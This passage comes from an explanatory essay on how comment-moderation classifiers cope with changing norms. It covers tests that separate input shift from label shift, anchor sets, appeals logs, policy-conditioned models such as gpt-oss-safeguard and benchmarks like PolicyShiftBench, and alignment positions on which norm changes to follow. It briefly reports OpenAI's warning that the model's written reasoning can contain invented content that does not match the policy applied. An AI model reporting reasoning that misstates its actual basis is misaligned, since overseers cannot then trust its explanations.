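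In simulations with 8,000 labelled cases from each period, the test detected a change of labels in a small subgroup only 56% of the time, though two older tests did so only 26% and 6% of the time. It detected a change of inputs in such a subgroup 94% of the time. Singh and colleagues designed the test mainly for tables of data, although they also detected drops in accuracy on Civil Comments. To explain a drop on text, the newspaper would have to supply concepts in advance, such as whether a comment names a politician.

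*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) also breaks the performance gap down by individual variable. It separates a set of baseline variables from the other inputs, then divides the effects of those other inputs and of the labels among the variables using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors.

In one case study by Singh and colleagues, a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from one hospital to another. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits for both inputs and labels, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. A newspaper could have the same problem if new software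 stopped storing the comment each reader was replying to.

### The DataShifts estimator

The DataShifts algorithm of Chen and Xia measures both shifts even when source and target have no inputs in common. It pairs source comments with target comments so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, apart from a small penalty that spreads the pairs out and makes the solution unique. The distance between the paired comments then indicates how much the inputs have changed, and the difference between their labels is the estimate of concept shift:

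estimated concept shift = Σ (weight of the pair) × |Y_S − Y_T|, summed over all pairs

In high-dimensional data, two samples from the same period can look far apart because of sampling variation alone. The algorithm corrects for this by splitting each period's sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and allowing for it in the distance between periods. Its estimate of concept shift has no such correction for noisy labels. If 15 of 20 annotators would reject a comment in both periods, two annotators, one drawn at random from each period, would disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. For such comments the estimate would be 0.375, even though the norm hasn't changed. Chen and Xia prove that the bias is always upward and that it disappears if each input has exactly one correct label.

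Pairing different comments can also produce a concept shift when the norm hasn't changed. When type A shrinks and type C grows, 40% of the pairs match a type A comment with a type C comment. Suppose 10% of type A and 50% of type C are unacceptable, and comments are paired without regard to the verdicts. Half of these pairs then have different labels, which gives a concept shift of 0.20. Chen and Xia designed this measure for a bound on the classifier's error, and it is valid there, but a newspaper shouldn't read it as the share of labels that a new norm has reversed.

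In experiments, the estimated bound followed the actual error well. A network was trained on 60 families of enzymes to predict how well each enzyme withstands heat, then tested on 120 other families. The bound was usually a little above the error, and the large concept shift between families explained why thousands of entrants in a public competition had found the task so hard. The bound also followed the error on handwritten digits whose colours changed. On photographs, drawings and other styles of picture, it was much looser but still rose and fell with the error. None of these tasks involved a norm, and all required labels from both source and target.

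### Judging the same comments again

An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of comments that moderators judge again at intervals. Because the comments stay the same, a change in their mix can't explain a change in the verdicts. The newspaper still has to allow for labeller instability, since people in the experiment by Keswani and colleagues often contradicted their own earlier answers.

It can do this by getting two independent verdicts on each comment within each period, as well as comparing verdicts across periods. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the probabilities that a labeller rejects comment x in the earlier and later period. Two verdicts from the earlier period differ with probability 2r₁(1 − r₁), two from the later period with probability 2r₂(1 − r₂), and one from each with probability r₁(1 − r₂) + r₂(1 − r₁). Subtracting the average of the within-period figures from the cross-period figure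 leaves

(r₂(x) − r₁(x))²

Averaged over the anchor set, this difference is zero if P(R|x) has stayed the same for every comment, however inconsistent the labellers are.

Suppose two verdicts from the same period differ on 10% of comments, and a new norm reverses the correct label on 5%. Verdicts from different periods then disagree on 10% of the unaffected comments and 90% of the reversed ones, which makes 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14%. To tell 14% from 10%, the newspaper needs enough comments in each of two groups, one judged twice in the same period and the other judged once in each. The usual formula for the size of each group is

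n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86] / (0.14 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,030

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the archive already contains the earlier verdicts for the cross-period group, the comparison requires about 3,100 new verdicts. A reversal on 1% of comments would raise disagreement only to 10.8%, and detecting it would take about 22,800 comments per group.

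A newspaper needs far fewer comments if it suspects that the reversals are concentrated in a particular category. If they are all in type B, they affect one in six type B comments and raise disagreement on that type to 23%, so about 120 type B comments per group are enough.

The direction of the changes also helps distinguish a ban from random inconsistency. Random inconsistency produces as many switches from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" as the reverse, while a ban produces only the first kind. By comparing the number of switches in each direction, the newspaper could detect the 5% reversal with about 550 comments judged once in each period. But labellers who have become stricter for some other reason would also produce an imbalance, and a revision that bans some comments and permits others might not produce one.

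Measuring labellers' inconsistency in only one period can be misleading. If the norm stays fixed but each labeller's rate of random mistakes rises from about 5% to 10%, labellers will disagree about 9.5% of the time within the earlier period, 18% within the later period, and 14% across the two. The cross-period figure is about halfway between the within-period figures, which suggests that labellers have become less reliable rather than that the norm has changed.

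The same people should judge the anchor set each time, and the wording of the question should stay the same, since a change in either can alter the labels even if the norm hasn't changed. The order of the comments should vary, and the sessions should be far enough apart that people don't remember their answers. It also helps to keep the mix of comments the same in each session, because of the effect Levari and colleagues found when violations became rare. If moderators' verdicts change in their daily work but not in these sessions, the mix of comments they see at work may be influencing them.

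If the rule is written, moderators can judge the anchor set under the old and new wordings in the same month. Any differences then come from the wording, apart from random inconsistency. If the norm is what readers currently find unacceptable, keeping the same labellers helps less. A fixed panel may grow stricter while the readership doesn't, or stay the same while new readers bring new opinions. The newspaper would need to survey a fresh sample of readers each time and compare how many reject each comment.

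Anchor sets also become outdated. A joke about a politician may read differently after his death, so moderators can reach a new verdict on the same text because its circumstances have changed. An anchor set from last year also contains no chatbot comments, so it can't show how moderators would have judged them then. The newspaper can add new comments each quarter, but it can track verdicts on each comment only from the date it was added.

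### Appeals, reversals and policy logs

Most platforms also collect evidence during routine moderation. When a reader appeals a rejection, someone judges the same comment again, as with an anchor set. But readers choose which decisions to challenge, and hardly anyone appeals when their comment is accepted.

Appeals against a classifier's flags can hide a new ban, as can checking only the flagged comments. If a newspaper bans a type of comment it used to allow, every appeal against flags on that type should succeed before the ban and none after it, so the classifier seems to have improved. If the newspaper relaxes a rule instead, more appeals should succeed. A sudden change in the share of successful appeals, in either direction, is worth investigating, especially if it affects only one type of comment.

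When an appeal succeeds, the newspaper should record whether the original decision was wrong under the rule at the time or the rule has changed since. Meta's restoration of the Kenyan comment containing "tugeges" fits either explanation, so a record that said only "restored" would not show whether Meta's older removals for the same word had been correct.

A policy log can help date a change. It should list revisions to the rule, the labelling instructions and the threshold for removal, along with the day moderators began using each one. If the error on type B jumps on the day of a ban and the errors on types A and C don't, the ban is the likely cause. If all three errors jump, a software fault or a new team of moderators is more likely.

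The log shows what the newspaper told its moderators, which may differ from what they do. An unwritten standard can change without a log entry, and an editor may call a revision a clarification even though it reverses many verdicts. Relabelling an anchor set under the old and new wordings would show how much the revision changed.

### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose the newspaper knows only that its classifier used to disagree with moderators on 9% of comments and now disagrees on 43%. It could proceed as follows.

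1. Check whether anyone has changed the software, the labelling team or the wording of the question, and correct any fault. People may have made such changes without recording them, so it is worth asking the staff as well as reading the log.

2. Read the policy log and list the comments that each revision should affect. An announced ban on mocking politicians would lead the newspaper straight to type B. An empty log doesn't prove that the norm is unchanged.

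3. Compare the old and new comments with a discriminator, and read the comments that it dates most confidently. The newspaper would find the growing controversy in this way. It might also find differences that don't affect acceptability, and it would learn nothing about the ban.

4. Have moderators judge a random sample of recent comments, including some that the classifier accepted. This gives the current error without the bias of appeals and flags. A small group of badly affected comments may still be too rare to notice, so the newspaper should take extra comments from any category it suspects, and weight them when it calculates the total.

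5. Split the rise in error between inputs and labels, and state the order. The newspaper would attribute 10 points to inputs and 24 to labels. If some recent comments have no counterpart in the archive, it should report their error separately, because no split can show whether the norm for them has changed.

6. Judge an anchor set again, concentrating on the categories where the labels seem to have changed. If verdicts across periods differ no more than verdicts within them, the label term may come from a hidden context, such as a missing thread, or the set may be too small. If they differ more, P(R|x) has changed for those comments.

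7. Ask whoever is responsible for the norm to judge the comments whose verdicts changed, and to give reasons. If the editor says that the old verdicts were right when moderators gave them and are wrong now, the norm has changed and the newspaper should relabel that part of the archive. If she says that the new verdicts are mistakes, the moderators need retraining and the old labels can stay. She may also find that she has no settled view, in which case she has to make a decision before anyone can label those comments correctly.

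## Giving the classifier the current rule as text

Once the newspaper knows that its norm has changed, it has to relabel part of its archive and retrain the classifier. A *policy-conditioned classifier* is meant to avoid this work by taking two inputs, the comment and the current written rule. When an editor revises the rule, the newspaper replaces the old text with the new, and the classifier applies it to the next comment.

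An ordinary classifier estimates P(Y | x) under whatever norm its labellers followed. A policy-conditioned classifier estimates

P(Y | x, r)

where r is the text of the rule. Its training data consist of items, rules and the label each item deserves under each rule. A revision changes r, which is part of the input, and leaves the trained function alone. This treats a changed norm as a missing input and supplies it. Unlike a version number, a text such as "comments may not mock politicians" consists of words that have probably appeared in other rules.

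The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to such a classifier, because the strict world and the lenient world now supply different inputs. But the new rule never occurred in training, so its importance weight is still undefined and no theorem guarantees that the classifier will apply it correctly. In the running example, if b is the classifier's error on type B under the ban and its errors on types A and C stay the same, the total error on the source mix is

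0.03 + 0.30 × b + 0.03

If the classifier ignores the new text, b is 90% and the total is 33%, as before. If it applies the ban as well as it applied the old rule, b is 10% and the total is 9%. The total therefore depends on b, which can only be measured by experiment.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two policy-conditioned models that anyone can download. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy can be about anything, such as a gaming forum's ban on discussing cheating or a review site's ban on reviews that look fake. OpenAI contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from labelled examples.

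The models are a public version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments about how a policy applied. OpenAI often starts with strict policies when it launches a new model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Each adjustment is a planned concept shift, and OpenAI says that changing the policy text is faster than retraining a classifier.

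OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model applied several policies to the same text and got credit only if it was right about all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models OpenAI built them from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This scoring gives low figures even to models that are usually right about each policy. If a model were right about each of seven policies 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all seven only 48% of the time. The test doesn't show what happens when one of the policies changes.

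OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Having a model read a policy for every item is also slow and takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. To save time, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on a relevant subject, and Safety Reasoner judges only that content.

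If a newspaper copied this arrangement and its fast classifier selected comments that resemble past violations, the classifier would pass only about a tenth of type B comments to the rule-reading model after the ban. The newspaper could avoid this by having the classifier select every comment that mentions a politician.

The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which rule it applied. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy in the prompt.

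One can also use the rule's text before training, to produce the training data. In *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025), language models write examples that comply with a policy or break it, and other models score each one from 1 to 5. A small classifier then learns from the scores and never needs the policy itself. It runs 5 to 100 times faster than models that read the policy each time. The method assumes that policies seldom change, since every revision means generating new data and retraining.

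### Training under a single rule

If every training example comes with the same rule, a classifier can fit the data equally well by applying the rule or ignoring it. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) show what can happen as a result in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, using SafeEditBench, a benchmark of 62 pairs of images. In each pair, an image editor made an unsafe picture safe with a small change, such as replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled the pictures under five policies, from L1, which allows everything in the set, to L5, which bans even a kiss and makes 59% of the pictures unsafe.

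The researchers trained a general vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. Some training was supervised, and the rest used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct verdicts. The scores are F1 percentages, except under L1, where no picture is unsafe and the score is accuracy.

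| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised, under L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised, under L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Supervised, under L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement, under L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement, under L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

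After supervised training under L1, the model called every picture safe whatever the policy said. This is an extreme case, because every training label was "safe" and the model could fit them all perfectly without using the policy or the picture.

The other rows give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that guardrails can't generalise across policies. Supervised training under L5 lowered the score under L1 by 7 points and under L2 by 1, but raised it slightly under L3 and L4. With so few pictures, differences of this size depend on a handful of verdicts. The untrained model was also poor at applying policies. Its F1 score under L5 was 70.3, lower than the 74 a program would get by blocking every picture.

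### A score for reversals

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, to measure whether a model changes its verdict when the rule changes. It pairs each of 265 images with seven or eight different sets of policies, for a total of 2,000 test instances. For 262 of the images, the correct verdict is "pass" under some sets and "block" under others, so no model can do well by judging the image alone.

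The labels come from a two-step procedure:

1. Three vision-language models record facts about the image, such as whether it contains nudity, a real weapon or a medical setting. The majority decides each fact, and in a larger collection of 8,973 images the three models agreed on 97.5% of them.
2. A short program applies the policy to these facts. Under a medical policy, for example, it allows nudity in a medical or educational setting, while under a strict family policy it blocks all nudity.

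Each instance includes one policy from each of seven categories, and the program blocks the image if any of the seven policies does. When a policy changes, the researchers can run the new program on the stored facts and easily trace every reversed label to a particular change in the rule.

It also limits the benchmark to rules that a program can apply. Balagopalan and colleagues found that labels derived from features are stricter than the verdicts of people who apply the rule directly, and the benchmark's computed labels could be too. People who judged the images without knowing these labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of the policy.

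The *reversal score*, which Song and colleagues call the Policy Shift Score, uses every pair of instances that have the same image and category but opposite correct verdicts. For each image and category, it takes the share of pairs in which the model is right about both instances, then averages these shares. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that tosses a coin for each verdict scores 0.25 on average.

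The F1 score doesn't penalise a fixed verdict in this way. If half the instances should be blocked, a program that blocks everything has an F1 score of 67. One small general model had an F1 score of 65.9 on part of the benchmark, with an accuracy of 50% and a reversal score of 2.0, so it was probably blocking nearly everything.

| Model | Average F1 | Average reversal score | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, held-out policies |
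|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 70.1 | 78.3 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 86.3 | 69.9 |
| People | 90.1 | not reported | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, hardly ever reversed its verdict correctly. GPT-5.4, a large general model from OpenAI, got fewer than half the reversals right. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the task to make PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which is far smaller than the leading general models but handled reversals much better.

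The classifier's accuracy fell from 86.3% on policies like those in its training to 69.9% on held-out policies. There it was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 and less accurate than Gemini, neither of which had the special training. The held-out policies were also harder for most of the general models, though not for people, so unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the drop.

The trained model's reversal score fell much less, from 73.8 to 70.4. The model still changed its verdict in the right places for most images, but it made more mistakes overall. The two measures can diverge because the reversal score gives every image and category equal weight and leaves out those with no reversal.

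### Training on matched pairs

Song and colleagues trained their model in two stages. In the first, they gave it images with sets of policies and shuffled the order and names of the policies, so that it couldn't learn to associate a verdict with a policy's position in the list. In the second, they used matched pairs in which the image and the category were the same, but one policy blocked the image and the other allowed it. If s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", each pair adds a penalty of

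max(0, m − [s(with the blocking policy) − s(with the allowing policy)])

where m is a margin that the engineers choose. Suppose m is 1. If the model scores the image 2.0 under the blocking policy and 1.8 under the allowing one, the penalty is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, there is no penalty. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score, so it pays the full penalty on every pair, and it can't reduce the penalty by getting better at recognising nudity or weapons.

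Without this penalty, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. This was below the 72.9 it had reached after the first stage, so the extra examples made the model worse when the training didn't compare them in pairs.

*SingGuard* (2026), from researchers at Ant Group, applies a similar approach to conversations that include images. The researchers edit a rule, for instance by adding an exemption or widening its scope, and relabel the same content under the edited rule. They warn that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a model will adapt to it. In their tests with changing rules, accuracy was 64.7% for a general model and 74.2% for their specially trained one.

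It is less clear whether a model should write out its reasoning before it decides. In the first stage of their training, Song and colleagues got an average F1 of 64.0 from a 7B model that reasoned first and 72.9 from one that answered at once. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found the opposite with text. They tested models on policies unlike the ones in training, including some that contradicted them, such as a policy that allows slurs in a game. Training with written reasoning raised the average F1 from 0.845 to 0.878, a larger gain than on ordinary safety tests. The disagreement may come from the difference between images and text, or from the quality of the reasoning in the training data.

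### Moderation under Bluesky's policy

The benchmarks with changing rules use policies that researchers wrote for those benchmarks. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on the real policy of the social network Bluesky, which has 177 rules and is about 3,000 words long. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand, including 1,000 drawn at random. Of those 1,000, 2.7% broke the policy.

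The shortest prompt contained only the names and definitions of the policy's violations. Longer prompts added the reasons for the policy, the detailed rules and exceptions, or both. With definitions alone, models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A newspaper that wants a model to apply its rule should therefore include the exceptions, even if they make the text much longer.

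The researchers also tried replacing the detailed policy with past decisions, ten for each type of violation and ten on safe posts. On the random posts, the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with written instructions and 0.59 with examples, while Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. The random posts contained only about 27 violations, so the 0.01 difference between instructions and examples is not meaningful. Typical examples of each violation worked best, while examples chosen for their similarity to the post being judged led the models to flag too many posts.

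Using examples took much more time or money, because every query included dozens of posts and their images. With examples, one model that the researchers ran themselves took about six and a half times as long, and two commercial models cost 2.7 and 32 times as much.

Llama Guard 4 did badly on the random posts too, with an F1 score of 0.14 using its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4, the general model Meta made it from, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Together with Llama Guard 4's reversal score of 1.6, these scores are good evidence that training a model on one fixed set of categories makes it less able to follow another.

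All these tests used a single version of Bluesky's policy. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a revised policy could replace the old one in the prompt, but they say that how models respond to such changes is still an open question.

### Revisions that the text records

A rule-reading classifier is best suited to a revision that somebody has written down and dated, like the ban on mocking politicians. Suppose such a classifier is wrong on 15% of comments of every type, under either rule. Its total error is 15% both before and after the ban. The newspaper's existing classifier does better before the ban, at 9%, and much worse after it, at 33%. Until the newspaper has retrained its own classifier, it could send comments about politicians to the rule-reading one and keep the existing one for the rest. If that selects exactly type B, the total error is

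0.03 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.105

The rule-reading classifier could also relabel old type B comments for retraining. Moderators would need to check a sample, because the retrained classifier would learn any systematic mistake in those labels.

This works only as well as the text describes the norm. In its 2025 revision, for example, Meta deleted some entries without saying whether the posts they had covered were now acceptable, so a model can't determine from the new text how to classify those posts.

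Many norms are unwritten. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026), a study of WhatsApp groups, notes that Reddit and Twitch moderators and WhatsApp group administrators often enforce uncodified rules. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), the specific criteria that moderators use often remain vague or implicit even where a community has written rules. If readers gradually turn against jokes about religion and the newspaper has no written rule about such jokes, there is no text to put in the prompt.

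The same difficulty arises when a rule's words stay the same but people read them differently, as can happen with "contemporary community standards" in the obscenity test. If x and r are unchanged, the estimate of P(Y | x, r) is unchanged too, however much the community has changed. The two-worlds argument applies again, with people reading the words strictly in one world and leniently in the other. The newspaper can solve this by writing the new reading down as an explicit revision of the rule, but somebody has to notice the change first.

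Models also differ in how they apply the same text. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the full Bluesky policy and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions. The models tended to cite the same rules when they agreed on a verdict and different rules when they disagreed. For a crude insult to Christians, one cited the rule against intolerance and the other the rule against rudeness. Two of the researchers judged which model had decided better in such cases, and they agreed only a little more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.27). A newspaper that replaces one model with another may therefore change the norm it enforces without changing its written rule, as it might by hiring new moderators.

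### Recent examples in place of a rule

One reply is that recent decisions can take the place of a written rule when the norm is unwritten. If moderators have started to reject jokes about religion, the newspaper can give the model some of the jokes they rejected last week.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The system uses a library of 40,000 labelled past cases instead of a written rule. A model summarises each new post and quotes its most suspicious phrases, and the system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases. It gives the post the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none are, a person decides. To follow a new norm, the company changes the labels in the library without changing the models.

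The researchers tested the system on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which got a different label after a policy change. They report that it beat prompted and retrained models before and after the change. They also report that its highest precision for any of the four risk levels was 86.8% and its highest recall was 90.1%, so typical performance was lower.

CaseLaw avoids retraining but still needs labels. If the change affects a fifth of the library, the same share as in the test posts, somebody has to find and relabel about 8,000 cases. Until they do, CaseLaw will keep classifying new posts using labels based on the old norm.

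The Bluesky results also support the reply, since examples worked as well as written instructions with the best model. But Bluesky's categories include pornography, threats and self-harm, which appear many times in any large model's training data. A few examples may have been enough to indicate which familiar idea the label referred to. The examples also carried over Bluesky's mistakes. The researchers judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were in fact safe.

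*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick up a norm they can't have seen before. A newcomer model joined a group of models discussing difficult exam questions. The group followed an arbitrary hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke it. The newcomer had a record of the last ten discussions and could improve its exam results by following the rule. It mostly failed to follow the rule, even when the researchers used a leading commercial model.

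Adding a separate step to work out the rule helped, but the results varied widely with the kind of rule. In another test, the group's members also shared some habits that nobody enforced. Models copied these habits along with the rule, and kept doing so when the researchers penalised it. When describing the norm, one model listed the required symbol and three irrelevant habits as though all four were compulsory.

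A moderation model could make the same mistake. If all the recently rejected jokes about religion mention one bishop, the model might treat any joke about him as banned. Wynn and colleagues set a harder task than a newspaper would, because their models had to write text that obeyed the rule and got no response when they broke it, whereas moderators' decisions come with clear labels. A newspaper's unwritten norm is also rarely as arbitrary as "brimble". The newspaper could reduce the risk by choosing pairs of examples that differ mainly in the feature that matters, such as a rejected joke about a bishop's faith and an accepted one about his driving.

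## Which changes in a norm a classifier should follow

An anchor set can show that readers now reject jokes they used to accept, but not whether the newspaper should start rejecting them too. Similarly, Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier moral preference, the later one, both or neither if that person's preferences change.

### Two targets

A classifier can aim to identify either what a community now accepts or what is in fact acceptable. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, 2018) similarly distinguishes "mimetic" alignment, which copies the values people display, from "anchored" alignment, which starts from values with an independent justification. Kim prefers anchored alignment because copying risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what people ought to do from what they do.

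Suppose a classifier follows the newspaper's old norm perfectly, and the newspaper then bans mockery of politicians. The classifier's error rises from 0% to 30% when measured against the newspaper's current rule, but does not change when measured against what is in fact acceptable. If the old norm was right about everything, that second error is 0%, and retraining on the new rule would raise it to 30%. If the old norm was wrong only about mockery, the second error was already 30%, and retraining would remove it.

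On this second measure, the correct labels did not change. The ban changed only how often the newspaper misses violations or sees them where there are none, as a change of labellers might. An editor can check tired moderators' decisions against a written rule, but a moral controversy often has no independent test that both sides would accept, as Schuster and Kilov argued.

For a house rule, the first target is usually enough, because the newspaper decides what it prints. The second matters when an editor is choosing which rule to adopt, and when a system such as Delphi calls an act "wrong" without naming a community. Some philosophers hold that what is acceptable depends entirely on what people accept, or would accept after thinking it through. Even on their view, someone building a classifier has to choose between people's current verdicts and their considered ones.

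### Four positions

The simplest policy is for the classifier to follow the community's current norm. The community's members have to live with the norm, and an engineer who overrules them substitutes his own opinion for theirs. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives this policy some indirect support, because it questions whether it is useful to imagine that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help people discover. The main objection is that a community can be wrong. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and treats them as evidence about how a system should behave, not as the final standard.

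Under a more cautious policy, a classifier follows only changes made by an authorised procedure, such as an editor's revision or a statute. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* that a legal system has "rules of change", which determine who may alter its other rules and how. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules, principles and methods to help specify how AI systems should behave, alongside other approaches. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) favours standards that suit an AI system's social role, and says the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

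An authorised change usually has a date, a text and someone accountable for it. Following only authorised changes also prevents a classifier from copying moderators who have become stricter only because abuse is rarer. But the procedure for authorising changes can be slow or exclude the people they affect. Some rules also depend on community standards, as the American obscenity test does, so a classifier applying them still has to follow public opinion.

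Another option is to follow changes that people would endorse on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed in 2004, is a well-known version. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) summarises its target as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. *Justice After Identity* suggests as a model John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

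This policy can distinguish a reader who changes her mind after learning relevant facts from one who changes it after a smear campaign. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* similarly distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value changes, and argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. However, nobody can observe what people would think under ideal conditions. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, and that filter may reflect its designer's opinions. People might also still disagree after careful reflection.

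Finally, a classifier could keep a fixed standard. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, on the grounds that these help with almost any goal. A system with this floor would not deceive people even if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, whereas a system following extrapolated volition would. Above the floor, the proposal allows different values.

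*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that fixed values will not fit situations that AI creates. For example, once millions of people write with AI, whether a person wrote a text becomes an ethical question. The chatbot comments of type D raise this question for the newspaper. *The Specification Trap* adds that retraining on new preferences doesn't help, because people express them in the old concepts. This claim seems too strong, since an editor can write a rule about chatbot comments and have moderators apply it.

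### Two historical tests

Suppose a South Carolina newspaper in the 1850s had a classifier for advertisements, and someone submitted a notice offering an enslaved person for sale. The abolition of slavery is a standard example of moral progress, and *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as one.

As an example of a norm getting worse, suppose a German newspaper had a classifier for wedding announcements in late 1935. The Nuremberg Laws had banned marriages between Jews and non-Jewish Germans that September, and someone submitted an announcement of such a wedding.

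| Policy | Slave sale, 1850s | Wedding, late 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the present community | Accept or reject, depending on who counts | Uncertain, because people could not speak freely |
| Follow authorised changes | Accept until the 1860s | Reject |
| Follow reflective endorsement | Reject, if someone estimates it correctly | Accept, if someone estimates it correctly |
| Keep a fixed standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |

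In 1860, about 57% of South Carolina's people were enslaved. Most people polled might have rejected the advertisement if the poll had included everyone, but a poll limited to those who could vote would almost certainly have found that most accepted it. In Germany, the government controlled the press and punished dissent, so a classifier trained on published opinion would have learned what people dared to say.

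Following the authorised procedure gives the wrong answer in both cases. In his 1958 exchange with Fuller, which was partly about Nazi law, Hart held that a statute could be valid law and still too evil to obey. Fuller replied that a regime that relied on secret and retroactive laws had departed too far from legality for its commands to automatically count as law. But the marriage ban was public and applied to future marriages, so those two defects don't disqualify it as law. On Hart's view, a classifier could correctly classify the wedding as forbidden by law, and the editor would still have had a moral reason to print the announcement.

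Reflective endorsement gives the answers that most people would now give, but someone at the time would have had to estimate what people would endorse on reflection. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, called slavery "a positive good" in 1837, presumably after reflection. One could require people to give full weight to the interests of enslaved people when they reflect, but that requirement already contains most of the moral conclusion. The 1935 case is easier, because propaganda and threats are good reasons to distrust a change of opinion even without a theory of ideal reflection.

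How well a fixed standard works depends on what it contains. A standard fixed in South Carolina in the 1850s would have allowed slave sales in 1870, while one based on the German constitution of 1919, which declared all Germans equal before the law, would have allowed the wedding. The proposed floor doesn't clearly settle the case of slave sales, because an advertisement could describe an enslaved person accurately and comply with state law.

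A newspaper can apply different policies at different levels. Its classifier could follow only authorised revisions, while its editor treats readers' opinions as evidence, asks whether readers would still hold them if better informed, and refuses to adopt certain rules at all. This makes the classifier predictable, but the quality of the result depends on the editor's judgement.

### Learning the direction of change from history

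*ProgressGym* tests whether a model can learn how values change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained 18 language models on it, two for each of nine centuries, to represent people of the time. They then used 19 measures of moral views to score how well other models matched each century's values and predicted later ones.

With one common training method, models that followed each century's preferences scored 31.7 on the prediction task, while models that extrapolated a trend scored at most 31.3. With another method, extrapolation scored higher, 29.5 against 23.3. The researchers call these results exploratory and say their historical models reflect real trends only to a limited extent.

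A better forecast would still not determine which changes a classifier should follow. The prediction task scores a classifier on how close it comes to later values, whatever they are. In Germany, for example, a classifier from 1925 would have scored well if it had predicted the norms of 1935, under Nazi rule.

### When enforcement changes the norm

A classifier can also change the norm it is meant to track. Suppose the newspaper wants to reject whatever most of its readers find unacceptable. Of every 100 readers, 45 object to jokes about religion and 55 don't, but the classifier wrongly rejects the jokes. If 15 of the 55 stop reading the newspaper, 45 of the remaining 85 readers (53%) object, so the mistaken label becomes correct even though nobody has changed their mind.

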